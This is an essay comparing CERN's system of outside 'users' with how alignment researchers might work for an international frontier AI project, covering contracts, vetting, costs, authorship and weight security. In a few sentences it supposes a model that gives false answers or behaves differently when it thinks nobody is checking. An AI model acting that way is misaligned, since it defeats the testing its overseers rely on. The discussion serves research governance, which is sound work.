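# CERN's user model and whether alignment researchers could work the same way

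## What a CERN user is, and the question for AI alignment research

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border near Geneva. European governments founded it in 1954. Its 25 Member States govern it and pay most of its budget. The newest, Slovenia, joined in June 2025, according to CERN's annual report. The laboratory's core mission is fundamental research in particle physics (CERN, 2026), which produced 160,860 scientific and technical publications between 1989 and 2024, or about 4,468 a year. Its best-known machine is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre underground ring in which two beams of protons travel in opposite directions and cross at four points. At each crossing, a detector as big as a building records what flies out of the collisions.

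Most of the scientists who use those detectors work for universities and national laboratories around the world, not for CERN. CERN registers them as "users" and supplies the beams for their experiments. The same arrangement might suit AI alignment research. Several authors have proposed that states develop the most capable AI systems in one shared project, which would need researchers to check that its systems do what people intend. Many of the researchers who could do that already have jobs elsewhere and may have good reasons to keep them.

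### Staff and users

CERN's *Our People* says that staff help design, build and operate the research infrastructure, which means the accelerators and everything that keeps them running. Users do the experiments. They build the detectors, run them while the beams circulate and analyse the data. CERN formally classes users as "associated" personnel, who have a contract of association with the laboratory rather than a contract of employment.

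A CERN user might be a physicist who holds a post at an Italian university and works on ATLAS, one of the two largest LHC experiments. The university is her home institution, which pays her salary and can call her back to teach. CERN is the host laboratory, which provides beams, space and services to an experiment it does not own. She does her scientific work within the ATLAS collaboration, the group of institutions that builds and runs the detector and publishes the results. She may work from an office in Geneva for years without ever being employed by CERN.

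The distinction between CERN's staff and its users is less clear in daily work than on paper. Staff also help to prepare and run the experiments and analyse the data, so a physicist employed by CERN and one employed by a university may work side by side doing much the same job.

At the end of 2025 CERN had 12,639 users, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). On the other side were 2,575 full-time-equivalent posts on CERN's budget (two half-time employees make one full-time equivalent) and 1,235 fellows and graduates, mostly scientists and engineers early in their careers who come to CERN for a limited term. That makes nearly five users for every post, or a little over three if one adds the fellows and graduates to CERN's side. The figures for 31 December of earlier years look like this:

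| | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users (headcount) | 12,428 | 11,233 | 12,370 | 12,639 |
| Posts on CERN's budget (full-time equivalents) | 2,530 | 2,526 | 2,524 | 2,575 |
| Fellows and graduates (headcount) | 770 | 783 | 1,002 | 1,235 |

The ratio overstates the users' share of the work because CERN counts each user as one person, however much of the year they spend on the experiment, but counts its own posts by working time. Many users are on site only part of the time. Some scientists and other visitors come for a seminar, while others stay for months or years. If the average user gave a fifth of a working year to CERN's experiments, 12,639 users would supply about 2,530 years of work annually, slightly less than the budgeted posts do. If the average were a half, they would supply about 6,300. Both shares are hypothetical, and we can't choose between them from a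 headcount.

Time spent in Geneva also doesn't measure users' work very well. Our Italian physicist can analyse collisions from her desk at home, and CERN and its partners have built a large computing system for people who work this way. CERN reports that in 2025 the LHC's computing system transferred data around the world at 70 gigabytes a second and ran 1.5 million jobs a day. So the five-to-one ratio overstates the users' share of the labour, but a count of the people on site on an average weekday would understate it.

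The table also shows that the number of users fell by 1,195, almost a tenth, between 2019 and 2021, during the worst of the pandemic, while the number of budgeted posts fell by four. By 2025 the number of users had more than recovered. (The steep rise in fellows and graduates is partly due to reclassification, because a new graduate programme absorbed some older schemes in 2023.) CERN did not employ the users who left, so it did not have to lay them off and recruit them again. A host laboratory that works this way can grow and shrink without changing its payroll, but it has less say over who stays, because whoever pays a physicist largely decides whether to keep her on an experiment.

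A good part of the workforce is still in training. At the end of 2025, the experiments had 3,677 PhD students in total, including 1,225 on CMS and 1,200 on ATLAS, the two largest LHC experiments. CERN's own doctoral student scheme had 258 people. By comparison, running the LHC took 294 full-time-equivalent staff that year.

### Where the users come from

CERN (2025) mapped its users at the end of 2024 by the location of their home institution rather than by nationality, so an Indian physicist at a university in Milan appears under Italy. Of about 12,400 users, 7,704 belonged to institutions in Member States. Italy had the most of these, with 1,657, followed by Germany with 1,260, the United Kingdom with 1,029 and France with 856.

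Institutions in the United States, which has only observer status at CERN, accounted for 2,101 users, about one in six and more than any other country. China, which takes part through a cooperation agreement, accounted for 472, more than Spain or Switzerland. India had 158, Pakistan 35, Israel 75 and Iran 18. Altogether, nearly two in five users had a home institution outside the Member States.

A laboratory that plans to publish its results has little reason to worry about any of this, but security officers at a project with information to keep secret would check the list of countries first.

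### Alignment research and access to models

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. The checking is necessary because nobody writes the behaviour of a modern AI model line by line. Developers set up a network with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure gradually changes those numbers until the network does well on an enormous quantity of text and tasks. The resulting numbers, called the model weights, determine how the model will respond, but a person cannot tell by inspecting them whether the model will be honest, or whether it will behave the same way when it has no reason to think anyone is testing it.

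When someone types a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic using the model's weights, and turns the final layer's output into a reply. Research on the model depends heavily on how much of this process the researcher can access.

Black-box access means being able only to send a model inputs and read its outputs. Anyone with a commercial chatbot account has it. A researcher with this access can ask a model ten thousand questions and look for false answers, and can learn a good deal that way, but has no evidence beyond the answers.

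White-box access means being able to inspect or change the model's internal computation. A researcher could record the numbers the middle layers compute while the model gives a false answer, and compare them with those from a true one. She could alter some of them and see whether the answer changes. She could also train the model a little further on new examples and check how much of its good behaviour remains.

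Researchers can have white-box access without having a copy of the weights. The project could keep the weights on its own computers, run the experiments that researchers submit and send back the results. Whether that is good enough for serious work is an empirical question, and an important one, because the weights are what a project would most want to protect.

The comparison with physics is weaker here. The LHC is too large to steal. Its collision data are portable in principle, but they came to 252 petabytes in 2025 alone, and it is hard to see what harm a thief could do with them. A model's weights, however, are a file that can fit on a portable drive, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, alter it, and try to train away its safeguards, and the developers cannot recall the copy. How strong the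 protection should be depends on who is likely to try to steal the file, and security analysts have defined a scale of protection levels.

### A project that does not yet exist

An international frontier project would be a body through which several states jointly develop the most capable AI systems. One argument for it, much like the argument for CERN, is that the equipment costs too much for most institutions to buy alone. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the cost of training frontier models already exceeds the budgets of academic and open-source groups. If the trends of that time continued, it would also become too high for nearly every company except Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, their partner AI developers, and their Chinese equivalents. States could pool their money to build the computing clusters.

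Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) notes that there have been various proposals of this kind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) In its summary of a related article, Forethought observes that such proposals generally require all frontier development to take place inside the project. At present, an alignment researcher whom one AI company turns away can try another. If a single project held all the frontier models, researchers without access to it would have none to study.

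No international frontier project exists. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. It combines public computing capacity with private investment, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The planned non-profit research laboratory has €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027. The laboratory is to work on frontier models to make Europe less reliant on American and Chinese providers. It has not opened yet, but it could become an international frontier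 project if its models are among the most capable in the world.

### The question in two parts

Could alignment researchers keep their jobs at universities, institutes and companies while contributing to an international frontier project, the way users contribute to CERN's experiments? And could the project admit them and still keep its models secure?

It is easy to admit outside researchers or to protect a model's weights, but hard to give outsiders enough access to be useful while keeping the weights secure. A project could admit thousands of outside researchers at little risk to the weights if it gave them only black-box access, but it might then get little from them that it couldn't have got from paying customers. It could also protect its models by keeping out everyone except a small, closely vetted staff.

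One attraction of the user arrangement is independence. A researcher paid by a university has less to lose by reporting that the project's newest model is unsafe than an employee whose career depends on the project. But the project still has leverage over the researcher if it can withdraw her access at will.

It is also unclear where the line between staff and users would fall. At CERN, the accelerator crew can deliver protons without much concern for what the physicists hope to find in the collisions. Some alignment research can be separated in the same way, since an outsider can test a finished model that other people trained. But some of it involves changing how the model is trained, which is more like adjusting the accelerator. CERN already allows some overlap, since staff can analyse data. An AI project might also need to let outsiders work on training, and they would be the outsiders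 closest to the weights.

The evidence on whether researchers could keep their jobs and still contribute comes from CERN's rulebooks and accounts, histories and surveys of outside users, and what happened when CERN broke with Russian institutes. The evidence on whether a project could admit these researchers and keep its models safe comes from the history of university scientists in secret laboratories, experiments on how much model access alignment research needs, security analyses, trials in which AI developers gave outsiders access, and proposals for staffing an international project.

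## What the employment rules say

CERN sets out a user's legal position in two documents. The Staff Rules and Regulations apply to all CERN personnel, whether or not CERN pays them, and each user signs a contract accepting these rules. The General Conditions apply to the universities and laboratories that take part in experiments, which must make sure the people they send comply.

### Employees and associates

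CERN's *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2007), as they stood in September 2016, divide the personnel into two categories. Employed members, who include staff and fellows, work for pay under the sole authority of the Director-General, the head of the laboratory. CERN appoints associated members, who include users, to take part in its activities.

Users come to CERN through an agreement between institutions, while some other associates come on an individual invitation, to exchange knowledge or to train. CERN's induction slides (2021) list users among the associates "for the purpose of international collaboration", which in the Staff Rules means people who join a collaboration that CERN has agreed with their home institution. CERN's *Home Institution Declaration (HID)* (2024), which an institution signs for each person it sends, requires a user's home institution to have a memorandum of understanding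 with CERN, or an equivalent agreement, that covers the user's work there.

However well qualified, a physicist cannot become a CERN user without a home institution. The Staff Rules let CERN waive the need for a home institution for some kinds of associate, but only in exceptional circumstances. If an AI project copied this rule, an alignment researcher working alone on a grant would have to find a participating institution willing to take responsibility for her.

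CERN amends the Staff Rules often. The current text, *Staff Rules and Regulations ed. 11* (2026), took effect on 1 July 2026. CERN restricts access to it but publishes lists of the pages it changes. The January 2023 list, *Staff rules and regulations*, covers almost the whole book, including the pages on categories, conduct and intellectual property. The July 2026 list, *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2026), covers disputes and discipline, among other things. Neither list gives the new wording, so any article in the 2016 text may have changed since. The basic division has lasted, though, because in the 2024 declaration an institution still certifies that its candidate will be an associated member of the personnel, subject to the Staff Rules, and that CERN will not employ her.

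### Which duties bind a user

Each article of the Staff Rules carries a label for the people it covers, which makes it easy to compare the two groups. These are the duties that matter most for an outside researcher, in the 2016 text:

| Duty | Employees | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Perform their functions with loyalty to CERN | Yes | No |
| Refuse instructions from governments and other outside authorities | Yes | No |
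| Accept the Director-General's authority | In all work for CERN | On site, in administrative matters |
| Get permission for outside professional work | Yes | No |
| Avoid acts that would harm CERN | Yes | Yes |
| Disclose conflicts of interest | Yes | Yes |
| Get written permission before giving personal opinions on CERN's functioning or activities | Yes | Yes |
| Get written permission before answering official requests for information about CERN's functioning or activities | Yes | Yes |

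Users could hardly accept the ban on outside instructions. It covers governments and "any other authority outside the Organization", which includes a user's university, and she has to follow her university's instructions to keep her job. The duty of loyalty raises a similar problem, because she already owes loyalty to her employer.

At CERN this does little harm, because the other physicists lose nothing if a ministry tells those at its national laboratory to concentrate on one kind of particle. But in an international frontier project, a ministry might tell its researchers to find out how a model was trained. A project could write a narrower ban for its users, letting universities direct their research but forbidding the users to pass on protected information, though CERN offers no precedent for such a rule.

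Under the rule in the last row of the table, a user whose government officially asks her about CERN's functioning or activities must get the Director-General's written permission before she answers. The Director-General may refuse only if CERN's interests or proper functioning require it. The user's duty to get permission has no time limit after her contract ends. The rule is only a partial limit on her government, which may still tell her what to work on.

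The Director-General's authority over users is also narrower than it is over staff. The Staff Rules describe it as administrative and apply it on the site. The General Conditions (CERN, 2008) are broader, since they make users subject to the Director-General's authority without using the word "administrative", but they leave each collaboration free to organise itself within the agreed terms. I take this to mean that the Director-General can close an unsafe experimental hall but has no authority to tell a user which analysis to run.

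CERN's rule on opinions limits the independence that would make outsiders valuable to an AI project. A CERN user needs written permission to give a personal opinion on how the laboratory works, until three years after she leaves. A companion regulation requires permission for public statements about CERN, except for communications directly related to its scientific activities. The exception is broad enough for a physics laboratory, because nearly everything its users want to publish is science.

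An alignment researcher would run into the boundary between scientific findings and opinions about the organization sooner than a physicist at CERN would. "This model gives false answers when it thinks nobody is checking" looks like a scientific finding, but "The project went on training the next model before it had fixed this one" looks like an opinion on how the project works, even though it may be the more important statement. A project that borrowed CERN's wording would probably let its director veto the second statement.

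### Registering a postdoctoral researcher

Suppose an Indian university in the CMS collaboration hires a postdoctoral researcher and wants to send her to Geneva for two years.

The university must already have a team leader, who represents it at CERN. CERN (2017) requires an authorised representative of each institution to appoint the team leader and one or two deputies for up to five years at a time. The experiment's spokesperson or contact person must agree to the appointments. The institution also appoints a safety correspondent, who can be the team leader, to pass on warnings about hazards such as radiation.

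The team leader, or someone acting for them, opens an online registration form. This should happen at least a week before the postdoc arrives, according to CERN's guide to the procedure, *EDH Pre-Registration form*. The postdoc fills in her personal details and attaches a copy of her passport and the Home Institution Declaration. The team leader checks her entries against the passport, states which experiment she will join and how much of the year she will spend at CERN, and signs. Users Office staff then check whether CERN already has a record of her, and sign too.

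Most of the promises are in the declaration. Someone senior at the university certifies that, throughout her contract with CERN, she will be employed, enrolled as a student, or supported by a grant or pension, and will have enough money to live on near Geneva. The university also takes responsibility for her health and accident insurance, which must be adequate in both Switzerland and France. If it cannot provide the insurance, she must buy it herself, but the university is still responsible for making sure she has enough. The signature is valid for six months.

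The head of the institute or of its administration can delegate this signature to the team leader. One person can then certify the postdoc's employment and insurance on the university's behalf, check her passport and approve her registration. This saves CERN a good deal of paperwork, but CERN relies heavily on that person being careful and honest.

Once the team leader submits the form, CERN automatically registers the postdoc as an external participant in the experiment, so she can begin working remotely. To become a user, she must go to the Users Office in person and then sign her contract electronically. CERN activates her new status and the access that comes with it only after she signs.

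Her first contract can last up to three years, and each renewal up to five. She does not have to live in Geneva for all of that time. CERN's *Documents for European / Schengen nationals* allows long-term contracts with an average presence as low as 5 per cent, or about 18 days a year.

### What CERN checks at the door

CERN's registration guide lists no security vetting, such as a criminal record check, an interview about foreign contacts or an inquiry by a security service. In its own instructions, CMS asks a new user for the declaration, a copy of her passport and, if she needs a visa, a copy of that too. After activating her computing account, she has five days to change her password and take a computer security course, or CERN disables the account.

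The Staff Rules would allow CERN to ask for more. Under the 2016 text, the Director-General must take steps to ensure that appointees are of the highest competence and integrity, and may request any references that seem necessary. New personnel must supply medical examination results and evidence of their nationality and qualifications. Anyone convicted of more than a minor offence must report it to the Director-General. These powers would let CERN look into a doubtful case, but they fall well short of the investigation a secret laboratory carries out before clearing someone to enter.

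Nationality is also no obstacle in itself to becoming a user. The Director-General must aim for a fair spread of nationals of the Member and Associate Member States among employees and among associates who come for exchange or training. The article that sets this aim does not cover associates for international collaboration, who include the users. This fits the map of home institutions, where institutions in the United States have more users than those in any Member State.

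The host countries do some of their own checking when a user needs a visa. CERN prepares an invitation letter for our postdoc, and France or Switzerland decides whether to let her in. A German colleague with the same job would need no visa. Once CERN has accepted someone, the host countries add few obstacles. In slides on CERN's legal status, Gröniger-Voss (2007) explained that national immigration and work-permit restrictions do not apply to CERN's employed or associated personnel, and that Switzerland and France give them the papers they need.

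CERN's own checks are mainly meant to establish that the postdoc is who she says she is, that a known institution has sent her, and that someone else will pay if she falls ill. A team leader who has worked with her can judge whether she is a good physicist, but lacks the training and records to find out whether a foreign intelligence service is paying her. The team leader may also be too short of staff to look hard for reasons to turn her away.

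### People who never come to Geneva

If the postdoc stayed in India, she would have "external" status instead of becoming a user. CMS gives user status to newcomers who come to CERN and external status to those who work remotely from their institute.

External status takes less paperwork. The team leader or the experiment's secretariat starts the registration, and the researcher supplies her details and a copy of her passport. She doesn't need a Home Institution Declaration, but the team leader signs as her guarantor on the university's behalf. She can ask for a computing account the day after the registration goes through. She has five days to pass the online security course and must also take a data privacy course. The registration can last up to five years.

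She signs no contract of association, so she is not a member of CERN's personnel, and the duties in the table above do not bind her. CERN could presumably close her account if she misused it, but any further action would be up to her university.

External status is the part of the CERN model closest to how alignment researchers would probably work in a frontier project. They have no detector to repair, so if the project ran their experiments for them, most could stay at home and send in their work over a network. At CERN, people who work this way have gone through the fewest checks and have the fewest obligations to the laboratory. A stranger in an experimental hall might get hurt, and CERN asks more of people who come in person. With a frontier model, a researcher who only logs in remotely may be the greater risk. A project would therefore have to tighten the requirements for external status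 most, perhaps by giving remote researchers a contract and the same confidentiality duties as people on site.

### Who pays for the postdoc

The General Conditions of 2008 require each institution to keep employing and paying the people it sends for as long as they are associated with CERN. Students must stay enrolled, and sponsored people must keep their sponsor's contract and funding. CERN's catalogue lists a 2020 revision, and a later draft memorandum for detector research still applies the Conditions to all experimental collaborations that CERN hosts.

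Practice is now a little looser than the 2008 wording. On the current declaration, the university names the employer separately from the home institution, and CERN's 2017 guidance allows a person to work for "the home institution or another institution". Our postdoc might work for a nearby research institute while the university takes responsibility for her at CERN, but CERN still does not become her employer.

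The university must make sure she is covered for illness, accidents and harm she does to other people. If her cover falls short, the university must reimburse CERN for any resulting costs. CERN also pays for insurance against claims for harm that users do to others while carrying out the experiment. The collaboration is responsible for anything beyond that policy's limits and exclusions. The policy may well cover a dropped magnet, but a stolen frontier model might do more damage than any university could pay for, and it is hard to imagine an insurer quoting a price for that risk.

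### Who disciplines her, and who owns what she invents

If the postdoc breaks CERN's rules, the Director-General can warn her, reprimand her, suspend her for up to six months or dismiss her. The other penalties, a pay cut and a demotion, don't affect someone without a CERN salary or grade. Under the 2016 text, the Director-General had to consult a board of three CERN staff members before imposing anything worse than a reprimand, but could dismiss her at once, without consulting the board, for particularly serious misconduct. CERN revised these pages in July 2026, so the procedure may have changed.

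If CERN dismisses the postdoc, she loses her access and her work in Geneva. Unlike a dismissed staff member, she does not lose her income, because her university still employs her and can decide for itself whether she did anything wrong. This gives her some protection if she has angered CERN by speaking out. It also means that dismissal, CERN's heaviest penalty, may not deter someone who already has what she came for.

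Under CERN's 2016 Staff Rules, the rights in anything a member of the personnel creates through her activities at CERN, including machines, software and know-how, pass automatically to the laboratory. She must report an invention immediately, and the Director-General decides whether it came out of her work there. The Director-General may also share the rights with her, transfer them to her or license them to her.

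But CERN can agree otherwise with her university, and the General Conditions of 2008 seem to be written as if it often will. They treat proprietary information as something that institutions contribute to the experiment, even if an institution develops it during the experiment. The other institutions get a free licence to use it for that experiment, but no further rights. So if our postdoc writes software for the detector, her university may own it. One would have to read the memorandum for her experiment to be certain.

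Before anyone started work, an AI project would need to settle who owns the methods its researchers develop. A method for finding deception in a model could be worth a lot of money to a company, and some alignment researchers would come from companies. Under CERN's default, the project would own the method, so those companies might refuse to send researchers. If the companies kept the rights, they would have a commercial reason to send people, and the project would have to decide what those researchers could take back to them.

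### Leaving

When the postdoc's two years end, the team leader must make sure she completes the departure formalities. She returns her access card, her French or Swiss residence papers and her dosimeter, the badge that measures her radiation exposure. She may also have to finish tax forms and settle the status of a tax-free car with French customs.

She might have to leave much earlier. Her contract of association ends if she loses her link with the university, if her insurance lapses, or if the university withdraws its consent. It also ends if the university and CERN stop collaborating, even if she has done her own work well. In other cases, if the Director-General dismisses her, she is normally entitled to one month's notice, compared with six months for most staff members on indefinite contracts.

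The user is therefore independent of CERN only to the extent that she depends on another employer. Her university can end her time at CERN as easily as CERN can, and a government that funds the university may be able to pressure it. An alignment researcher who wanted to publish an awkward finding about a frontier model would need both her employer and the project to keep letting her work there.

The rules and forms show who must pay if the postdoc falls ill and who can send her home, but it is harder to judge from them how well the arrangement works. Someone can sign a declaration without checking the insurance, and a rule that users need permission to speak doesn't show how often they ask for it or what happens to those who don't.

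## How costs, duties and credit are divided

A university that sends a physicist to CERN pays her salary and insurance and promises to help build the detector and keep it running. In return, she can use the collaboration's data and put her name on its papers. By April 2026, 176 institutions in 40 countries had made such promises to ATLAS, according to KEK's *第62回 LHC RRB 報告* (2026), a Japanese delegate's minutes of a meeting of the LHC experiments' funders. ATLAS had 6,014 active members. Most of them worked for universities that compete with one another for students and grants, and nobody had the authority to give all the members orders.

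### From a proposal to an approved experiment

*Organization and governance of the large LHC experimental collaborations* (Wells, 2022) describes how physicists propose an experiment to CERN. They must first form a provisional collaboration, which proposes a detector to a committee of independent experts. For the LHC, this is the LHC Experiments Committee. If the experts think the physics is worth doing and the detector would work, they recommend the experiment to CERN's Research Board. The Director-General chairs the Board, which also includes CERN's directors, its department heads and the chairs of the expert committees.

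The Board also considers whether the physicists can raise enough money and how much work the experiment would create for CERN's engineers. The CERN Council, in which the Member States vote, makes the final decision because it approves the laboratory's medium-term plan.

The experts keep reviewing an experiment after it starts. In April 2026, according to KEK, they praised ATLAS's results but wanted the collaboration to keep working on a faulty power converter and the shrinking schedule margin for its new inner tracking detector.

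An AI project could use a similar committee to decide which outside groups get access to its models and how much computing time they receive. An alignment researcher might run several experiments in a week, so sending each one to a board would be too slow. CERN avoids this problem by approving a collaboration's whole programme and leaving the individual analyses to the physicists. An AI project could do the same for most work, but it would probably want to review a few kinds of experiment separately, such as training a model to deceive people.

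### Promises that no court enforces

Once the Research Board has approved an experiment, each institution, or the agency that funds it, signs a memorandum of understanding with CERN. The memorandum sets out which parts of the detector the institution will build, what it will do to maintain them and who will remove them at the end.

Very little of this is enforceable. The agreement for running the CMS detector, CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding for Maintenance and Operation of the CMS Detector* (2002), is explicitly not legally binding. If an institution doesn't pay its share, the collaboration tries to settle the matter first, and then the funders do. If two funding agencies still disagree, the President of the CERN Council arranges arbitration.

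The General Conditions are binding. The 2020 edition, which replaced the 2008 text, is an annex to CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Detector Research and Development n (DRDn) Collaboration* (2024), a draft agreement for groups that develop new detectors. The Conditions require institutions to carry out a memorandum only on a "best-effort" basis. But they also make it hard for a university to leave, because the collaboration can normally keep using the university's equipment for as long as the experiment needs it. Under the CMS memorandum, a funder that wants to withdraw must give 18 months' notice and negotiate reasonable compensation.

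The LHC detectors work, so most institutions must have kept promises that nobody could have forced them to keep. One likely reason is that a piece of a detector is useless on its own, so a university that has spent ten years building one gets nothing back unless the other institutions finish theirs.

As an exception, the draft for detector developers makes its clauses on intellectual property, export controls and agreements with companies legally binding, presumably because a member could profit by breaking them. Much of what alignment researchers would handle inside a frontier project is commercially valuable or might fall under export controls. The project therefore could not rely on good faith nearly as much as CERN does, and it would need to add confidentiality to the list of binding clauses.

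### Who pays for what

Broadly, CERN pays for the accelerators and the institutions pay for the experiments. The details look like this:

| Cost | Who pays | How they divide it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and beams | CERN, with contributions from some non-member states | Through CERN's budget |
| Experimental caverns and radiation protection | CERN | Through CERN's budget |
| Parts of the detector | The institutions that build them | As agreed in the memorandum |
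| Equipment that serves the whole detector | All institutions, through a common fund | Usually by number of authors |
| Shared running costs | All institutions | By number of authors with a doctorate |
| Running costs of one part of the detector | The institutions responsible for that part | Often by share of its construction |
| Users' salaries | Home institutions | Each pays its own people |

Institutions mostly contribute to a detector in kind, by making parts for it. A university might spend years producing silicon sensors and then ship them to Geneva, but it still owns them. The memorandum values the sensors at their "core cost", which covers the components and outside labour the university paid for. The collaboration expects each institution's contributions, measured this way, to match its share of the experiment.

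The common fund pays for things that no single institution would want to build, such as the structure that holds the detector in place. It can be quite small, as in the draft for detector developers, under which every institution would pay 2,000 Swiss francs a year. But the common fund for ATLAS's current upgrade is about 24 million francs, judging by the figures in KEK's *第61回 LHC RRB 報告* (2025).

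Core cost leaves out the salaries of the institutions' own physicists, engineers and technicians. Wells says the full cost may be considerably higher but gives no figure, and nobody seems to have published one for ATLAS or CMS.

ATLAS had about 2,600 authors in April 2026. A research fellow at CERN costs the lab an average of €10,200 a month, including pension and health insurance. If every ATLAS author cost that much and spent half the year on the experiment, their employers would be paying roughly €159 million (148 million francs) a year for their work, ten times what ATLAS spent on shared running costs in 2022. This estimate may well be too high, since many authors are students and many universities pay less than CERN. But even at €4,500 a month each, the figure for a CERN doctoral student, the total would be about 65 million francs.

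One of the arrangement's most attractive features for an AI project is that other employers would pay for most of the outside labour. The project would have to supply the computing, which is expensive. Instead of magnets or sensors, alignment researchers' institutions could contribute tests for new models, software for inspecting the models, and people to maintain both.

### Dividing the running costs

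Every year a collaboration pays for gases, cooling, spare parts, servers and technicians. The CMS memorandum divides the shared costs among institutions according to how many authors with a doctorate or equivalent qualification each one has. The collaboration updates its list of these authors every year, as of 30 September. The institutions responsible for one part of the detector split the cost of running it.

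If they split it by their shares of construction, an institution's annual bill is

*S* × (*a* ÷ *A*) + *B* × (*c* ÷ *C*)

where *S* is the shared running cost, *a* is the institution's number of authors with a doctorate and *A* is the number in the whole collaboration. *B* is the cost of running the part of the detector that the institution helped to build, *c* is the core cost of what it contributed to that part, and *C* is the core cost of the whole part.

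In 2022, ATLAS's shared running costs were 14.73 million francs, excluding electricity, according to *Report by the Scrutiny Group* (Sandaker, 2023). That was 752,000 francs over budget, partly because the collaboration replaced the servers that help select which collisions to keep.

Suppose 2,000 ATLAS authors have doctorates and ten of them work at our Italian physicist's university. The university's share of the common costs is 10 ÷ 2,000, or half a per cent, which is about 73,700 francs. Suppose the university also built 4 per cent of a detector component that costs a million francs a year to run. That adds 40,000 francs, for a total bill of about 113,700 francs.

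The figure of 2,000 is a guess, but it can't be very far off. If all 2,600 authors in April 2026 had doctorates, each would cost about 5,700 francs a year at 2022 spending levels. If all 1,161 of ATLAS's doctoral students were among the authors, only about 1,440 authors would be charged for, at about 10,200 francs each.

ATLAS's older accounts show what the formula charged actual funders. CERN's *2007 and 2009 ATLAS M&O Budgets* (2008) puts shared costs at 10.5 million francs for 2007, before the LHC had produced any collisions. The estimate for 2009, which the collaboration was planning as its first full year of operation, was 16.3 million, including electricity. The funders' shares in that budget rise in steps of about 10,000 francs, which was evidently the charge per author. Italy's share was 1.75 million, so it must have had about 175 authors with doctorates. CERN paid a share like any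 other participant, because some of its staff physicists belong to ATLAS.

The 2009 budget also departed from the formula above. It divided the running costs of each part of the detector according to number of authors, then adjusted the result for what each funder had contributed to construction. The CMS memorandum doesn't prescribe a method for dividing these costs. Instead, the collaboration proposes one to its funders.

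Electricity costs are divided under a separate rule. CERN pays the Member States' share and part of the share of some non-member states that helped to build the LHC. The non-member states' power bill for ATLAS in 2022 was 735,000 francs.

Some other costs are hard to control. CERN's detector gas team had a budget of 238,900 francs for its work on CMS up to 2024, and 289,900 francs from 2025. Guida (2026) attributes the increase of about a fifth to higher costs for materials and technicians and to gas systems that have become harder to run.

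Charging by the author discourages institutions from adding the names of senior colleagues who do nothing for the experiment, since each name costs several thousand francs a year. Doctoral students add nothing to the bill, so institutions have a reason to bring them in. An AI project that charged the same way might get plenty of students and few experienced researchers, though it could change that by charging for computing time instead.

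### What the funders control

The agencies that fund an LHC experiment meet twice a year as its Resources Review Board, chaired by CERN's research director. Under the CMS memorandum, in the spring the collaboration presents its accounts and its estimates for the following year. A Scrutiny Group chosen by the Board examines them over the summer, and the Board approves the budget in the autumn. If the funders can't agree on the running costs or how to share them, the last agreed arrangement stays in force, so the disagreement doesn't shut down the detector.

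The funders can be strict about quite small amounts. In April 2025, according to KEK's *第60回 LHC RRB 報告* (2025), ATLAS's managers proposed a reserve of up to 2.4 million francs that they could spend quickly on problems with the upgrade, for example if they urgently needed a few more engineers. They planned to take the money from the common fund and ask the funders to cover any shortfall. One participant asked whether they could use leftover running-cost money instead. In October the funders approved the 2026 running budget but not the reserve. They still hadn't approved the reserve in April 2026, when the managers promised to return that October with a proposal based on new money.

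A detector takes many years to build, so ATLAS can probably tolerate an 18-month argument over a tenth of a common fund. A frontier AI project might train several generations of models in that time. If outside researchers found a worrying behaviour in a new model and needed more computing time to investigate it, they could not wait for two or three meetings of a funders' board. From the beginning, the project would need to give someone a reserve to spend.

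Each funder also has its own national procedure. In Britain, the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC) pays running costs to the experiments on behalf of the universities. Its guidelines for the current round (STFC, 2026) do not require physicists to bid for the shared costs of the LHC experiments, because the formula has already fixed them. Physicists must justify the costs of their own parts of the detector and supply a numbered list of the tasks they have promised to do, with the working time each will take. Awards are firm for the first two financial years and provisional for the third.

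### How a user becomes an author

Physicists have to do technical work for their experiment, in addition to their university's payments, before their names go on its papers. After our Italian physicist joined ATLAS, she had to complete a qualification task that the collaboration needed, such as calibrating part of the detector or testing software. The task takes about 80 working days, usually over a year. CMS has a similar requirement and counts the work in months.

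After a researcher has qualified as an author, her university still owes ATLAS service work every year, and the amount depends on how many authors the university has. The work includes night shifts in the control room, checking data quality and looking after ageing electronics. Few people go into physics to do these jobs, so a collaboration that relied on volunteers would soon run short of people to do them. The CMS memorandum sets out the principle that every institution helps run the detector and that those who supplied a piece of equipment also supply people to operate it. In 2007, ATLAS's institutions contributed 143 person-years of work on top of their payments, including 87 on core computing.

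About 2,600 of ATLAS's 6,014 active members were authors in April 2026. The others included master's students, technicians and newcomers who had not yet qualified for authorship.

A collaboration's authors normally sign all of its physics papers, whoever did the analysis. ATLAS produced 74 papers in 2025 and CMS produced 84, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report 2025*. An ATLAS physicist who spent most of that year repairing electronics could therefore have added 74 papers to her publication list, but a future employer may find it hard to tell what she did for any of them.

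Prizes can work the same way. The 2025 Breakthrough Prize in Fundamental Physics recognised 13,508 co-authors from the four large LHC experiments, including 5,345 from ATLAS, according to Columbia University's *Congratulations to the ATLAS Collaboration on being awarded the 2025 Breakthrough Prize* (2025). The $3 million went to the collaborations; split among the co-authors, it would have come to about $222 each. The prize covered papers from nine years of work, during which many people came and went, which helps explain why it named twice as many ATLAS authors as the collaboration has now.

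CERN doesn't impose this system. Under the General Conditions, each collaboration decides how to give credit. The draft for detector developers has a narrower rule, which limits a paper's authors to those from institutions that provided resources for the work. That rule might suit alignment research better, because a small group can do much of the research without the rest of the project.

But the broad rule gives people a reason to do routine work, which an AI project would also need. Someone must maintain the tests that every new model has to pass, repeat other people's experiments and read thousands of a model's answers. University researchers might do a few months of this each year if it put their names on all of the project's papers, as long as the project published enough papers to make it worthwhile.

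### Publishing the results and sharing the data
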